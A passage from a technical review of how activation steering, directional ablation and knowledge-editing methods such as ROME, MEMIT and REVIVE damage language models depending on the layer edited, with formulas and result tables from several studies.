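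That drop could mean that the layers after 30 are more fragile, or that the steering there was stronger relative to the residual stream. In this study, a coefficient of 1 adds a vector as long as the average gap between the two kinds of response along the steering direction at that layer. If that gap grows faster with depth than the norm of the residual stream, the same coefficient makes a proportionally larger change at layer 40 than at layer 20. The sweep held the coefficient fixed, not the relative strength, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

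Coherence is also a poor measure of knowledge. The researchers tested three methods on MMLU, using only the best layers. One method adds a fixed vector to every token, while target steering and mirror steering change only the tokens that a classifier places on the wrong side of a boundary.

| Trait and layer in Llama-3.3-70B | Method | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
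| Honesty, layer 26 | No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| | Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| | Target steering | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| | Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |
| Compassion, layer 29 | No steering | 25 | 88 | 82.2% |
| | Fixed vector | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| | Target steering | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| | Mirror steering | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

The fixed compassion vector barely changed the text's coherence but lowered the model's MMLU score by about seven points. Target steering for honesty lowered coherence by seven points and MMLU by 16. At higher coefficients, the fixed compassion vector pushed MMLU below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A layer can therefore look safe in a coherence sweep even though steering there substantially reduces the model's accuracy on knowledge questions. These data don't show whether the MMLU loss would have been smaller at layer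 20 or layer 35.

The choice of tokens to steer mattered as much as the choice of layer. When the researchers applied the fixed vector at layer 26 to only the response tokens, honesty rose to 38 and coherence was 91, compared with 75 and 89 when they also steered the prompt. Most of the benefit came from changing how the model processed the malicious instruction.

### Removing a direction at different depths

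Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, asked about the ratio directly, for directional ablation. The study follows seven concepts, among them negation, sentiment and credibility, through 35 models. At each layer, Henry compares texts that express the concept (class $A$) with texts that don't (class $B$):

$$S_\ell = \frac{\left\|\bar{x}^A_\ell - \bar{x}^B_\ell\right\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^A_\ell + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^B_\ell\right)}}$$

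The ratio divides the distance between the two class averages by a measure of how widely the activations scatter within each class. A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around one peak in this ratio, bounded by the low points on either side. The average model had 2.2 zones per concept.

Henry incorrectly predicted that ablating a concept's direction in the middle of a zone would give the most suppression for the least damage, measured as KL divergence on unrelated prompts. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the direction persisted through all layers after the zone, and removing it worked about equally well at any of them. Damage was lowest in the late layers, so the best ratio of suppression to damage came after the zone. In Qwen and Gemma models, the choice of layer mattered more. The two groups also differ in age and in how they encode word order, so the reason for the difference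 is unclear.

When suppression is the same at every layer, the layer with the least damage has the best ratio. A small change near the output should do little damage because few layers remain to respond to it. But suppression is also easier to achieve there on this measure. Removing the direction between the class averages eliminates their separation at that layer by construction, and Henry then measures how much separation is left at the last layer. A later ablation leaves fewer layers that could restore it. The model may also have already used the concept by then, in which case erasing it would change the measurement more than the behaviour.

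A small behavioural test gives some reason for this worry. In 27 of 28 models, ablation changed next-token predictions in a way specific to the direction. However, ablating at the peaks suppressed the concept no more than ablating at matched control layers. A companion paper covering 17 concepts in 28 models rates the original prediction as partly supported, because the zone was informative even though its peak was not the best place to ablate.

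These results come from the second version of the paper, dated August 2026, which corrects the first. It reports that none of Henry's seven predictions was confirmed, whereas the first version counted one as supported and another as partly supported. The second version also withdraws the claim that a concept's curve predicts whether the choice of layer will matter in a given model.

### Steering several layers at once

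Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered up to five layers at once in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, an open model from Cohere's research lab. They used 600 yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies, and counted an answer as correct if it fit the trait. Each model answered every question under two rules for setting the steering strength, which gave 2,400 evaluations.

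One steering method always steers the layers that have the largest average effect when steered individually. Steering one layer turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones. Steering five layers turned 249 correct answers into wrong ones but corrected only 228.

These errors occur on the target questions, so they are failures to control the trait, not losses in unrelated abilities. They happen partly because using a fixed set of layers pushes every answer the same way, although the trait calls for "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. In Llama, the method raised the probability of the right answer by about 10 to 19 points when that answer was "yes" but lowered it when the answer was "no". When Nelwan and Wicaksono instead used the known answer to pick the layers for each question, no correct answer became wrong.

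Loss of fluency is closer to collateral damage. The researchers had each model explain its answer in 200 tokens and measured the perplexity of the explanation with a separate model, GPT-2 Medium. They counted 942 severe failures, in which perplexity rose by more than 100. Almost all, 915, came from steering Llama at full strength towards a desire to create allies. Steering three layers produced 30 of these failures, four layers produced 261, and five produced 624. The text became repetitive, but the norm of the residual stream at the last layer stayed the same, so checking the norm would not have detected the collapse.

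The number of layers was probably not the cause in itself. The effective layers lie in a middle band where the vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama. If $K$ vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of $c$, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}.$$

For five vectors with $c = 0.65$, the sum has length 4.2, compared with 2.2 if they were at right angles. If the layers in between pass the additions on unchanged, steering five such layers at full strength shifts the activations more than four times as far as steering one. The second rule for strength divides each vector by $\sqrt{K}$, which reduces the length of the sum to 1.9.

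Halving the steering strength removed most of the harm. With the same layer-picking method on Llama and four steered layers, full-strength steering lowered the probability of the right answer by 4.0 points on average and raised perplexity by 143. With every vector at half strength, the probability rose by 10.1 points and perplexity rose by only 3.2. The full-strength vectors were too strong, so comparing one layer with five at full strength mostly compares a small total amount of steering with a large one.

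The choice of layers still affects how much a given dose achieves. In Llama, adding a third active layer in the middle band raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points, while adding one near the bottom raised it by 0.02. Vectors at the bottom do almost nothing at the tested strengths, so these results don't show how much harm they would do at a strength that had an effect.

### How steering compares with prompting

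Prompting is a simpler way to change a model's behaviour than adding or removing a direction. In SteerScope, a suite of tests published in October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompts, fine-tuning and many forms of steering, on two Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 target concepts, they scored how clearly each model expressed the concept in its answers and measured the side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and safety.

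Every steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt also caused more side effects on average. In the larger model, a learned method that steers all layers and adjusts its strength for each token raised concept expression by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but caused an average loss of 0.12 across the side effects. The model processes a prompt as ordinary text, which may keep the activations in regions that later layers handle well, whereas an added vector can push them outside those regions.

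As Yang and colleagues increased the steering strength, the target effect and the side effects generally grew together. Methods that learn their vector by training tended to have a better trade-off between the two than methods that compute it directly from activations. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering often kept its target effect but did more harm than in English, especially to fluency and the answer's relevance to the question. A setting that seems safe in English tests may therefore not be safe in other languages.

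The researchers did all single-layer steering at layer 20 because several earlier methods had used it, so the suite compares methods thoroughly but doesn't test different depths. A difference between its two models could come from their size or from layer 20 sitting at a different relative depth in each.

### Shaping the change to limit harm

If several features point in similar directions, moving the stream along one of them disturbs the others too. Nguyen and colleagues use this to look for a steered activation $x$ that reaches the required alignment with the target direction $d$ while disturbing everything else as little as possible. With all vectors scaled to length 1 and $h$ as the original activation, the method solves

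$$\min_x\; (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\|=1,\;\; d^\top x = \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the required alignment, no longer the coefficient of an added vector. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets how heavily changes in each direction are penalized. In practice, the researchers estimate it as the average of $hh^\top$ over activations from ordinary text, so it captures features that tend to occur together. If $\Sigma$ weights all directions equally, the solution is a plain rotation towards the target. Otherwise the method starts from an activation with the required alignment and moves step by step through the set of such activations, each time in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest.

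An invented example with three coordinates shows why a larger change can do less damage. The stream starts at $(0, 1, 0)$, the target is the first coordinate, and the required alignment is 0.5. Let $\Sigma$ have ones on its diagonal and a value of 0.8 linking the first and third coordinates. A plain rotation moves the stream to about $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$, a change of size 0.52 with a damage of 0.27. Moving it to $(0.5, 0.80, -0.32)$ instead is a change of size 0.62, but the damage is only 0.13 because the negative third coordinate offsets part of the disturbance to linked features.

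The method added 0.9% to 4% overhead when running the model. However, it tends to move activations in directions where they normally vary little, which may produce activations that ordinary text rarely produces. Whether this disrupts later layers probably depends on the layer and the size of the change.

Another way to limit harm is to leave alone the tokens that don't need steering. In the two selective methods of Herbster and colleagues, a token's projection $\rho = \hat{v}^\top x_\ell$ says how far it already lies along the steering direction $\hat{v}$, which has length 1. If $\rho$ is above the classifier's boundary $b$, nothing happens. Below the boundary, target steering moves every token to the same projection $p$, while mirror steering moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

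$$\text{target: } x_\ell \leftarrow x_\ell + (p-\rho)\,\hat{v} \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } x_\ell \leftarrow x_\ell + 2\alpha\,(b-\rho)\,\hat{v}$$

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target projection is at 10. Target steering moves a token at −3 by 13 and a token at −0.1 by 10.1. Mirror steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves the first by 6 and the second by 0.2. This explains why target steering for honesty caused a large loss on MMLU in Llama. Many tokens in ordinary exam questions fall near or just below the honesty boundary, and target steering moved them far past it even though they had nothing to do with honesty. In Qwen3.6-27B, however, target steering for honesty preserved capabilities.

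Selective steering also caused less repetition in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed vector but stayed stable with mirror steering.

Both selective methods kept the text coherent at every strength tested and worked over a wider range of layers than the fixed vector did. The sharp loss of coherence beyond layer 30 therefore came from applying a large fixed vector there, since the text stayed coherent when interventions at the same layers moved fewer tokens or moved them less.

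## How editing facts breaks a model, and the part the layer plays

Editing methods such as ROME calculate how much to change the model, whereas in steering an operator chooses the strength. For up to four facts in a thousand, the calculation is so far off that a single edit makes the model collapse.

### The MLP as a store of keys and values

ROME changes only the down-projection $W$ of one MLP, because its developers view the MLP as a memory. In this view, the vector of hidden values at a token is the key $k$, and $W$ turns it into the MLP's output, the value $v = Wk$.

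In the prompt "The president of the United States is", ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject, "States". The value at that token contains the information the model retrieves about the United States. ROME searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Joe Biden", then changes $W$ so that the same key produces $v_*$.

*KnowledgeDebugger* contrasts this view with an older one, in which each hidden neuron has its own key and value. In ROME's version, any vector of hidden values can be a key, so the memory has infinitely many keys and no clear borders between them. If two keys point in similar directions, changing the value for one partly changes the value for the other, even if they belong to unrelated facts.

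### Deriving the update

Let the columns of $K$ be keys collected from ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ the values that belong to them. ROME assumes that $W$ already fits these pairs as well as a matrix can, in the least-squares sense, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should still fit them as well as possible, but it must map the new key exactly to the new value:

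$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

Write $C = KK^\top$, and let $\lambda$ be a vector of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero and using the assumption about $W$ gives

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \lambda k_*^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat W = W + \lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_* = v_* - Wk_*$. The product $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$ is a single number, so we can divide by it. The weight change is therefore

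$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The column vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change in output needed to store the new fact. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines how much of that change each key receives, and $C^{-1}$ reduces its weight on directions that ordinary keys use often. The denominator scales the update so that $k_*$ receives exactly the needed change. With the same key in both places, the denominator is always positive, and it is tiny only if the key is very short compared with ordinary keys.

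### The discovery of disabling edits

Two groups reported in early 2024 that a single ROME edit could ruin a model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J one fact after another. ROME inserted nearly every fact until the model broke, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit. It forgot its earlier edits, failed four standard language tasks and could no longer learn new facts.

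Some single edits can break a model without any accumulated damage from earlier edits. The researchers found this by taking the facts that had triggered breakdowns and making each one the first edit to a fresh model. They called these disabling edits. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did.

The second group, Yang and colleagues in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, inserted each of the 21,919 false facts in CounterFact into a fresh copy of the model. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. In the worst case for GPT-2 XL, perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000, and the model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 45% to zero. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hardly change when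 at most 0.4% of edits cause collapse.

The facts look harmless, for example that IBM created Minecraft or that Canada is part of FIFA. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subjects were mainly single common words at the start of the prompt. In Llama 2 7B, they usually ended in a full stop, like "Call Cobbs, Jr."

The group used the first pattern to build a harder test. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false statements that each began with a well-known one-word subject, and 469 of them (34%) raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 1,000 when edited in. That is about a hundred times the rate in CounterFact.

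### Two different keys in one formula

The cause turned out to be a discrepancy between ROME's code and its published formula. ROME wants an edit to hold in many contexts, so it places several random texts before the subject and averages the resulting keys. Call this average $\bar k$, and call the key of the bare prompt $k^o$. The published formula uses the average key throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code mixes the two:

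$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^o}.$$

Multiplying this update by $k^o$ still gives $v_* - Wk^o$, so the edit works on the bare prompt and passes the usual test of success. For most facts, the two keys are similar and the mistake does little harm. But when the keys differ, multiplying one of them by $C^{-1}$ can make it almost perpendicular to the other, which brings the denominator close to zero.

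A hypothetical MLP with two hidden values shows the effect. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, and suppose editing the fact requires a change in output of length 10.

| | Keys match | Keys differ |
|---|---|---|
| Average key $\bar k$ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Other key in the denominator | (3, 0) | (0.01, 3) |
| Denominator | 9 | 0.03 |
| Norm of the weight update | 3.3 | 1,000 |
| Change in output for an unrelated key (1, 1) | 3.3 | 1,000 |

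With mismatched keys, the layer adds a vector of length 1,000 at a token unrelated to the fact. That vector would overwhelm almost anything else in the residual stream, and the same would happen at most other tokens.

The measured values have the same shape. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, compared the collapse cases with 1,000 normal ones:

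| Model | Average denominator, collapse cases | Average denominator, normal cases | Average norm of numerator, collapse cases | Average norm of numerator, normal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.04 | 9.60 | 169 | 80 |
| GPT-J | 0.04 | 12.78 | 140 | 89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 2.63 | 4.6 | 16.5 |

The numerators differ by a factor of four at most, and in Llama 2 they are smaller in the collapse cases. The denominators are 240 to 320 times smaller in the collapse cases, so they account for nearly all of the excess.

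### Why the start of the prompt matters

If the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, its bare key comes from the first token of the text, while its prefixed keys come from the same word further along. In GPT-2 XL, the two kinds of key lie in clearly separate regions. The first tokens of normal prompts show the same displacement, so the difference exists before any editing. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the collapse prompts, the keys moved back among the ordinary ones.

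Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B happen to avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject is never the first token. When the researchers removed the marker, all three models collapsed on the facts that had broken GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

The first token may be unusual because it can attend only to itself. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other, first tokens look like the rest. Position also has some effect. Giving the first token the second token's position vector lowered GPT-2 XL's average perplexity after the harmful edits from about 19,900 to 1,400, but it did not help GPT-J or Llama 2.

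Massive activations may explain this. They make the first token's normalized vector almost the same for any word, so its keys should be nearly identical too. At layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, which ROME edits by default, first-token keys are on average 0.58 from their centre, while keys of later tokens are on average 13.9 from theirs. This difference appears after layer 8.

The odd cases in Llama 2 fit this explanation too, because that model also has massive activations at the first full stop. The example prefixes in *Rebuilding ROME* end in a full stop. After such a prefix, the full stop in "Jr." is no longer the first, so it should lose its massive activation and produce a different key.

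This link is an inference from two separate lines of research. Yang and colleagues do not settle what causes the clustering, and some of their results fit this explanation poorly. They found no such clustering in Llama 2, Mistral or Llama 3, which is easy to explain only if the start marker was present during the measurement. The Llama 2 cases also did no damage in Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. A direct test would be to remove the massive activation in GPT-2 XL before layer 17 and check whether the bare keys move towards the prefixed ones.

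### The repair and its cost

One repair is to use the average key everywhere, as the published formula does. On the facts that had caused collapse, Yang and colleagues found that this kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity at 71 or below, compared with up to 26,085 under the old code. But the edits usually failed on these facts, succeeding only 5% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2. The edit now attaches the new value to the average key, while the test prompt still produces the unusual bare key.

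To remedy this, the researchers put one of the random prefixes before the prompt whenever someone used the edited fact. Success then rose to 100% in the two older models and 91% in Llama 2, but reworded questions still worked only 17% to 33% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues called their own version of the repair r-ROME and ran 5,000 edits in a row on GPT-J. They also tried using the bare key everywhere, which they called p-ROME:

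| After 5,000 edits in a row | New answer beats the old one | Also in reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME code | 62% | 59% | 52% |
| r-ROME (average key) | 98% | 96% | 60% |
| p-ROME (bare key) | 99.9% | 94% | 53% |

Both repairs work far better than the original code, which suggests that the mismatch causes the damage. An unusual first-token key seems to do little harm when the formula uses it consistently.

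The results in the last column are less encouraging. When r-ROME was tested on the same facts one at a time, neighbouring facts ktheir answers 81% of the time. A model equally likely to favour the original or the inserted answer would score about 50%. After 5,000 edits, r-ROME preserves most of the model's fluency but leaves it less reliable on many facts near the edited ones.

In 2026 *KnowledgeDebugger* reproduced the main pattern with three new edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL. The subject was several tokens at the start of the prompt in the first edit ("Sri Lanka"), a single token in the middle in the second ("Germany"), and a single token at the start in the third ("China"). Only the third edit caused collapse, raising perplexity 50-fold. In that edit, the denominator and the norm of the update both differed by three orders of magnitude from their usual values of around 10. With the repaired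 formula, all measures returned to normal. Three edits cannot establish a rate, but each one changes a single condition, and the results match what the explanation predicts.

### How damage builds up over many edits

Repairing the formula stops single edits from causing sudden collapse, but repeated editing still degrades the model. Even before the model broke down, Gupta and colleagues saw neighbouring facts change more often with each batch of ROME edits. GPT-J's scores on the four language tasks also slowly declined.

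MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, lasted longer. GPT-J broke down after roughly 1,400 single MEMIT edits, and by then it had forgotten about a third as many earlier edits as it had with ROME. The facts that triggered the breakdown did not cause one when the researchers edited them first, so MEMIT's collapse does depend on the accumulation of edits. The gradual phase is not always mild, however. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT destroyed the model's ability to recognize paraphrases long before the general breakdown.

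The edited weights also grow. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* found that the sum of the absolute weights in the edited matrix of GPT-2 XL rose by 317% over a run of ROME edits and by 61% with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. Setting more of each ROME update to zero brought the values recalled by the edited model closer to those of the original.

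Editing can still damage a model when its weights grow slowly, though. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues tested several methods by making 107 normal edits in a row to Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move raised perplexity from 37 to about 2,170, whereas ROME left it almost unchanged. Norm growth is a useful warning sign for ROME and similar methods, but a poor basis for comparing them with methods that work differently.

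Gupta and colleagues explain the breakdown as a loss of compatibility. The other layers were trained to work with the original layer's output, and the edited layer's output eventually becomes too different for them to use. This is plausible, but it leaves open which changes would preserve compatibility.

### The directions that edits disturb

A more specific account comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. Like Shihab and colleagues, they use the singular value decomposition:

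$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term takes the input's component along a direction $v_i$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along a direction $u_i$. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

The researchers rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B from only their strongest terms. Terms that held 5% of the total strength recovered about 63% of the model's original performance on a set of language classification tasks. The researchers then added noise of the same overall size to different groups of terms. Noise in the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest had almost no effect.

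The second result may partly reflect the experiment's design. Each group held a tenth of the total strength, so the groups with the strongest directions contained fewer of them, and the same amount of noise disturbed each direction more. Still, the result agrees with the large loss of mathematical ability that Shihab and colleagues found after deleting the strongest directions.

The next experiment made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, in 20 rounds of 100. Performance was stable at first, fell quickly after round 10 and was almost gone by round 20. The strongest directions in the matrix gradually rotated, and by the end they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. But the overall similarity of the strong part of the matrix dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the rotation caused the failure.

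The proposed remedy, REVIVE, provides a better test because it intervenes. It expresses each update in the directions of the original matrix and deletes every component that reads from or writes to a protected direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>k}\sum_{j>k} \left(u_i^\top \Delta\, v_j\right) u_i v_j^\top.$$

The user sets $k$, the number of strong directions to protect, by choosing a share of the total strength. The remaining update goes into directions in which the original matrix is weak.

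After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| | New answer beats the old one | Neighbouring facts keep their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7% | 90% |
| MEMIT | 62% | 48% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 96% | 62% |
| NSE | 78% | 86% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 99% | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that NSE, a method designed for long sequences of edits, scores high on neighbouring facts partly because an edit that fails to change the model also leaves the neighbours unchanged. MEMIT's 62% is misleading too. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, MEMIT's success rate after the same number of edits was 0.08%, and REVIVE raised it to 83%.

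Without REVIVE, the model had lost nearly all of its performance on the classification tasks after 3,000 edits with MEMIT, and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit, a stronger method. The versions with REVIVE kept 86% of that performance on average after 10,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues also continued to 20,000 edits on CounterFact, where REVIVE still considerably improved the success rate and the text's fluency.

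REVIVE is good evidence that changes to the strong directions cause much of the harm. But it also limits the growth of the weights, so the two explanations are hard to separate. At layer 3 of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the matrix norm from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE. When the edits outweigh the original matrix by about 200 to 1, the original's strongest directions can hardly remain the strongest. The drop from 90% to between 62% and 66% for neighbouring facts means that a model can keep its general abilities while many of its facts become unreliable.

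### Where the facts are and where to edit them

Both kinds of collapse depend on the size and direction of the update. Depth may still matter for a disabling edit, since the first-token keys of GPT-2 XL cluster only after layer 8. The same faulty code might therefore do less damage at layer 5 than at layer 17. Experiments on disabling edits have mostly used each method's default layer, which ROME's developers chose by causal tracing for their method.

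Causal tracing takes three runs of the model. The first processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally. The second adds noise to the input vectors of the subject, so that the model becomes less sure of "Paris". The third keeps the noise but restores the original activation at one layer and token. The importance of layer $\ell$ is the probability that this restores:

$$I_\ell = p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise, layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{noise}).$$

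ROME's developers found the largest effects in the MLPs of the early and middle layers and concluded that facts are stored there. The method is better at identifying a region than a single layer. A common version restores ten neighbouring layers at once, and the post *But is it really in Rome?* notes that the result is spread over several consecutive MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

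A larger problem is that the layer with the strongest tracing effect is largely unrelated to the layer where editing works best, which *KnowledgeDebugger* reports as a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues. This result makes more sense if an edit overrides the stored fact than if it replaces it.

Another of *KnowledgeDebugger*'s cases suggests this. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", a token linked to South Africa first appears among its top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" is already the top candidate at layer 24, so the inserted answer takes a different and much earlier route. Gupta and colleagues found a related weakness in edits made with ZsRE questions. About 70% of the successful edits disappeared when the model had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question.

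### Golden layers

If tracing does not find the best layer, one can try them all. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this with r-ROME in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, on five sets of facts. They wanted to know whether one fixed layer, which they call a golden layer, could work for every fact nearly as well as the best layer for each fact.

Editing one fixed layer usually worked about as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, one fixed layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 99.9% on ZsRE, compared with 100% when each fact had its own best layer. Rewrite accuracy is the share of tokens in the new answer that the model predicts correctly. The largest gaps, of six to eight points, came from WikiBio, a set of longer biographical statements. Even these gaps exaggerate the advantage of separate layers, because choosing the best of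 dozens of results after seeing them biases the score upward.

Testing every layer is slow, so the researchers also developed a score that needs no editing. For each query $Q$ in a small sample, they compute the gradient of the loss on the old answer $K$ and on the new answer $K'$, using only the weights of layer $\ell$. They then multiply the two gradients and add up the results:

$$\phi_\ell = \sum_{Q} \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}(Q, K)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}(Q, K').$$

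The researchers exclude layers with extreme values, then choose the layer with the highest score. A score is high only when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. If the gradient for the new answer is large, a small change in the weights can make that answer noticeably more likely. The researchers prove that a higher score lowers an upper limit on how much the weights need to change, and they argue that this should protect unrelated knowledge. However, the proof covers a small gradient step rather than ROME's own update, and the size of a change has been an unreliable guide to damage elsewhere.

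On ZsRE, the score did find better layers for rewriting (the study counts locality token by token):

| Model | Choice of layer | Rewrite accuracy | Accuracy on reworded prompts | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Causal tracing | 96.7% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| | Three random layers, average | 85.4% | 59.2% | 97.0% |
| | Gradient score | 98.5% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Causal tracing | 95.9% | 88.6% | 99.2% |
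| | Three random layers, average | 95.8% | 81.2% | 98.9% |
| | Gradient score | 96.3% | 89.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Causal tracing | 85.8% | 70.4% | 94.2% |
| | Three random layers, average | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| | Gradient score | 95.4% | 88.0% | 77.4% |

Editing the layer that gave better rewriting lowered locality by less than a point in GPT-2 XL and not at all in Llama 2, but by 17 points in Gemma 3. On WikiBio, though, the gradient score beat causal tracing in Gemma on both measures, by 13 points on rewriting and about 15 on locality.

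Datta and colleagues chose their golden layers for rewrite success. The layers with the least spillover were usually somewhere else:

| Set of facts | GPT-2 XL: best for rewriting / locality | Llama 2 7B: best for rewriting / locality | Gemma 3 12B: best for rewriting / locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 19 / 47 | 10 / 3 | 18 / 11 |
| WikiBio | 19 / 47 | 13 / 23 | 13 / 15 |
| WikiCounterfact | 15 / 47 | 12 / 30 | 13 / 46 |
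| WikiRecent | 17 / 47 | 19 / 24 | 19 / 46 |
| CounterFact | 18 / 47 | 4 / 2 | 35 / 0 |

In GPT-2 XL, the last layer always had the best locality, though that doesn't make it a good place to edit. Few computations remain after it to spread the change, but many edits there may fail, and failed edits score very well on locality. A fair search for the safest layer would compare locality only among layers where edits succeed equally well. In the other two models, the safest layer varied too much between sets of facts to single one out.

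Locality also measures only a narrow part of collateral damage. In one test, Datta and colleagues inserted longer passages of text and then measured general knowledge with MMLU. Gemma 3 scored 67.4% when they edited the layer chosen by causal tracing and 69.6% when they edited the layer chosen by their own golden-layer method. Editing the layer chosen by SaLEM, an older method that uses only the gradient for the new answer, did the least damage, with a score of 72.9%. The choice of layer can therefore change scores on unrelated knowledge by several points.

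The clearest effect of depth appeared after only ten edits in a row. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers applied the same ten WikiCounterfact edits with the same repaired method at layers chosen in three ways. With the gradient score, rewrite accuracy was 98% and locality 49%. With causal tracing, they were 74% and 40%. At the layer that SaLEM picked, they were 3% and 0.1%, so the model had lost nearly all the new facts and changed almost all of its predictions on unrelated prompts. Only the choice of layer varied, so it must explain the difference, though this was one short sequence of edits in one old model.

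## What happens when one band of layers is trained

ROME calculates one update for one fact. Training has no such formula, and developers control which layers it changes mainly by freezing the others. Training a single band of layers shows how far the effects of a learned change spread from a known depth.

### Adapters confined to a few layers

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices:

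$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank, and $c$ is a fixed scale. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix that produces attention queries has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-4 adapter for it has 32,768, or about 0.2% as many. Low rank limits the directions of the change but not its size, so an adapter with few entries can still do a lot of damage. The adapter also acts on every text the model processes, including those where the model's behavior didn't need to change.

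When only layers 8 to 11 have adapters, layers 0 to 7 process a given text exactly as before and layers 12 onwards keep their original weights, so any damage must start in the trained layers.

### Three maps of the same failure

A model that solves a mathematics problem may fail when the problem contains a few typos. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, found that which layers are responsible depends on how one measures responsibility. They corrupted problems in six ways, including typos, scanning errors and words that sound alike, and tested five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters.

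Their sensitivity map shows where the corruption changes the residual stream most. With $\bar{x}_\ell$ for the stream averaged over all tokens of the text, the layer-wise representation divergence (LRD) is

$$\mathrm{LRD}_\ell = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{x}_\ell^{\,\text{clean}},\ \bar{x}_\ell^{\,\text{corrupted}}\right).$$

The causality map comes from activation patching, a method related to the causal tracing used in knowledge editing. The researchers took problems that a model solved in their clean form but failed in a corrupted form. They ran the model on the corrupted version of each problem, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the clean version, and counted how many problems the model now solved.

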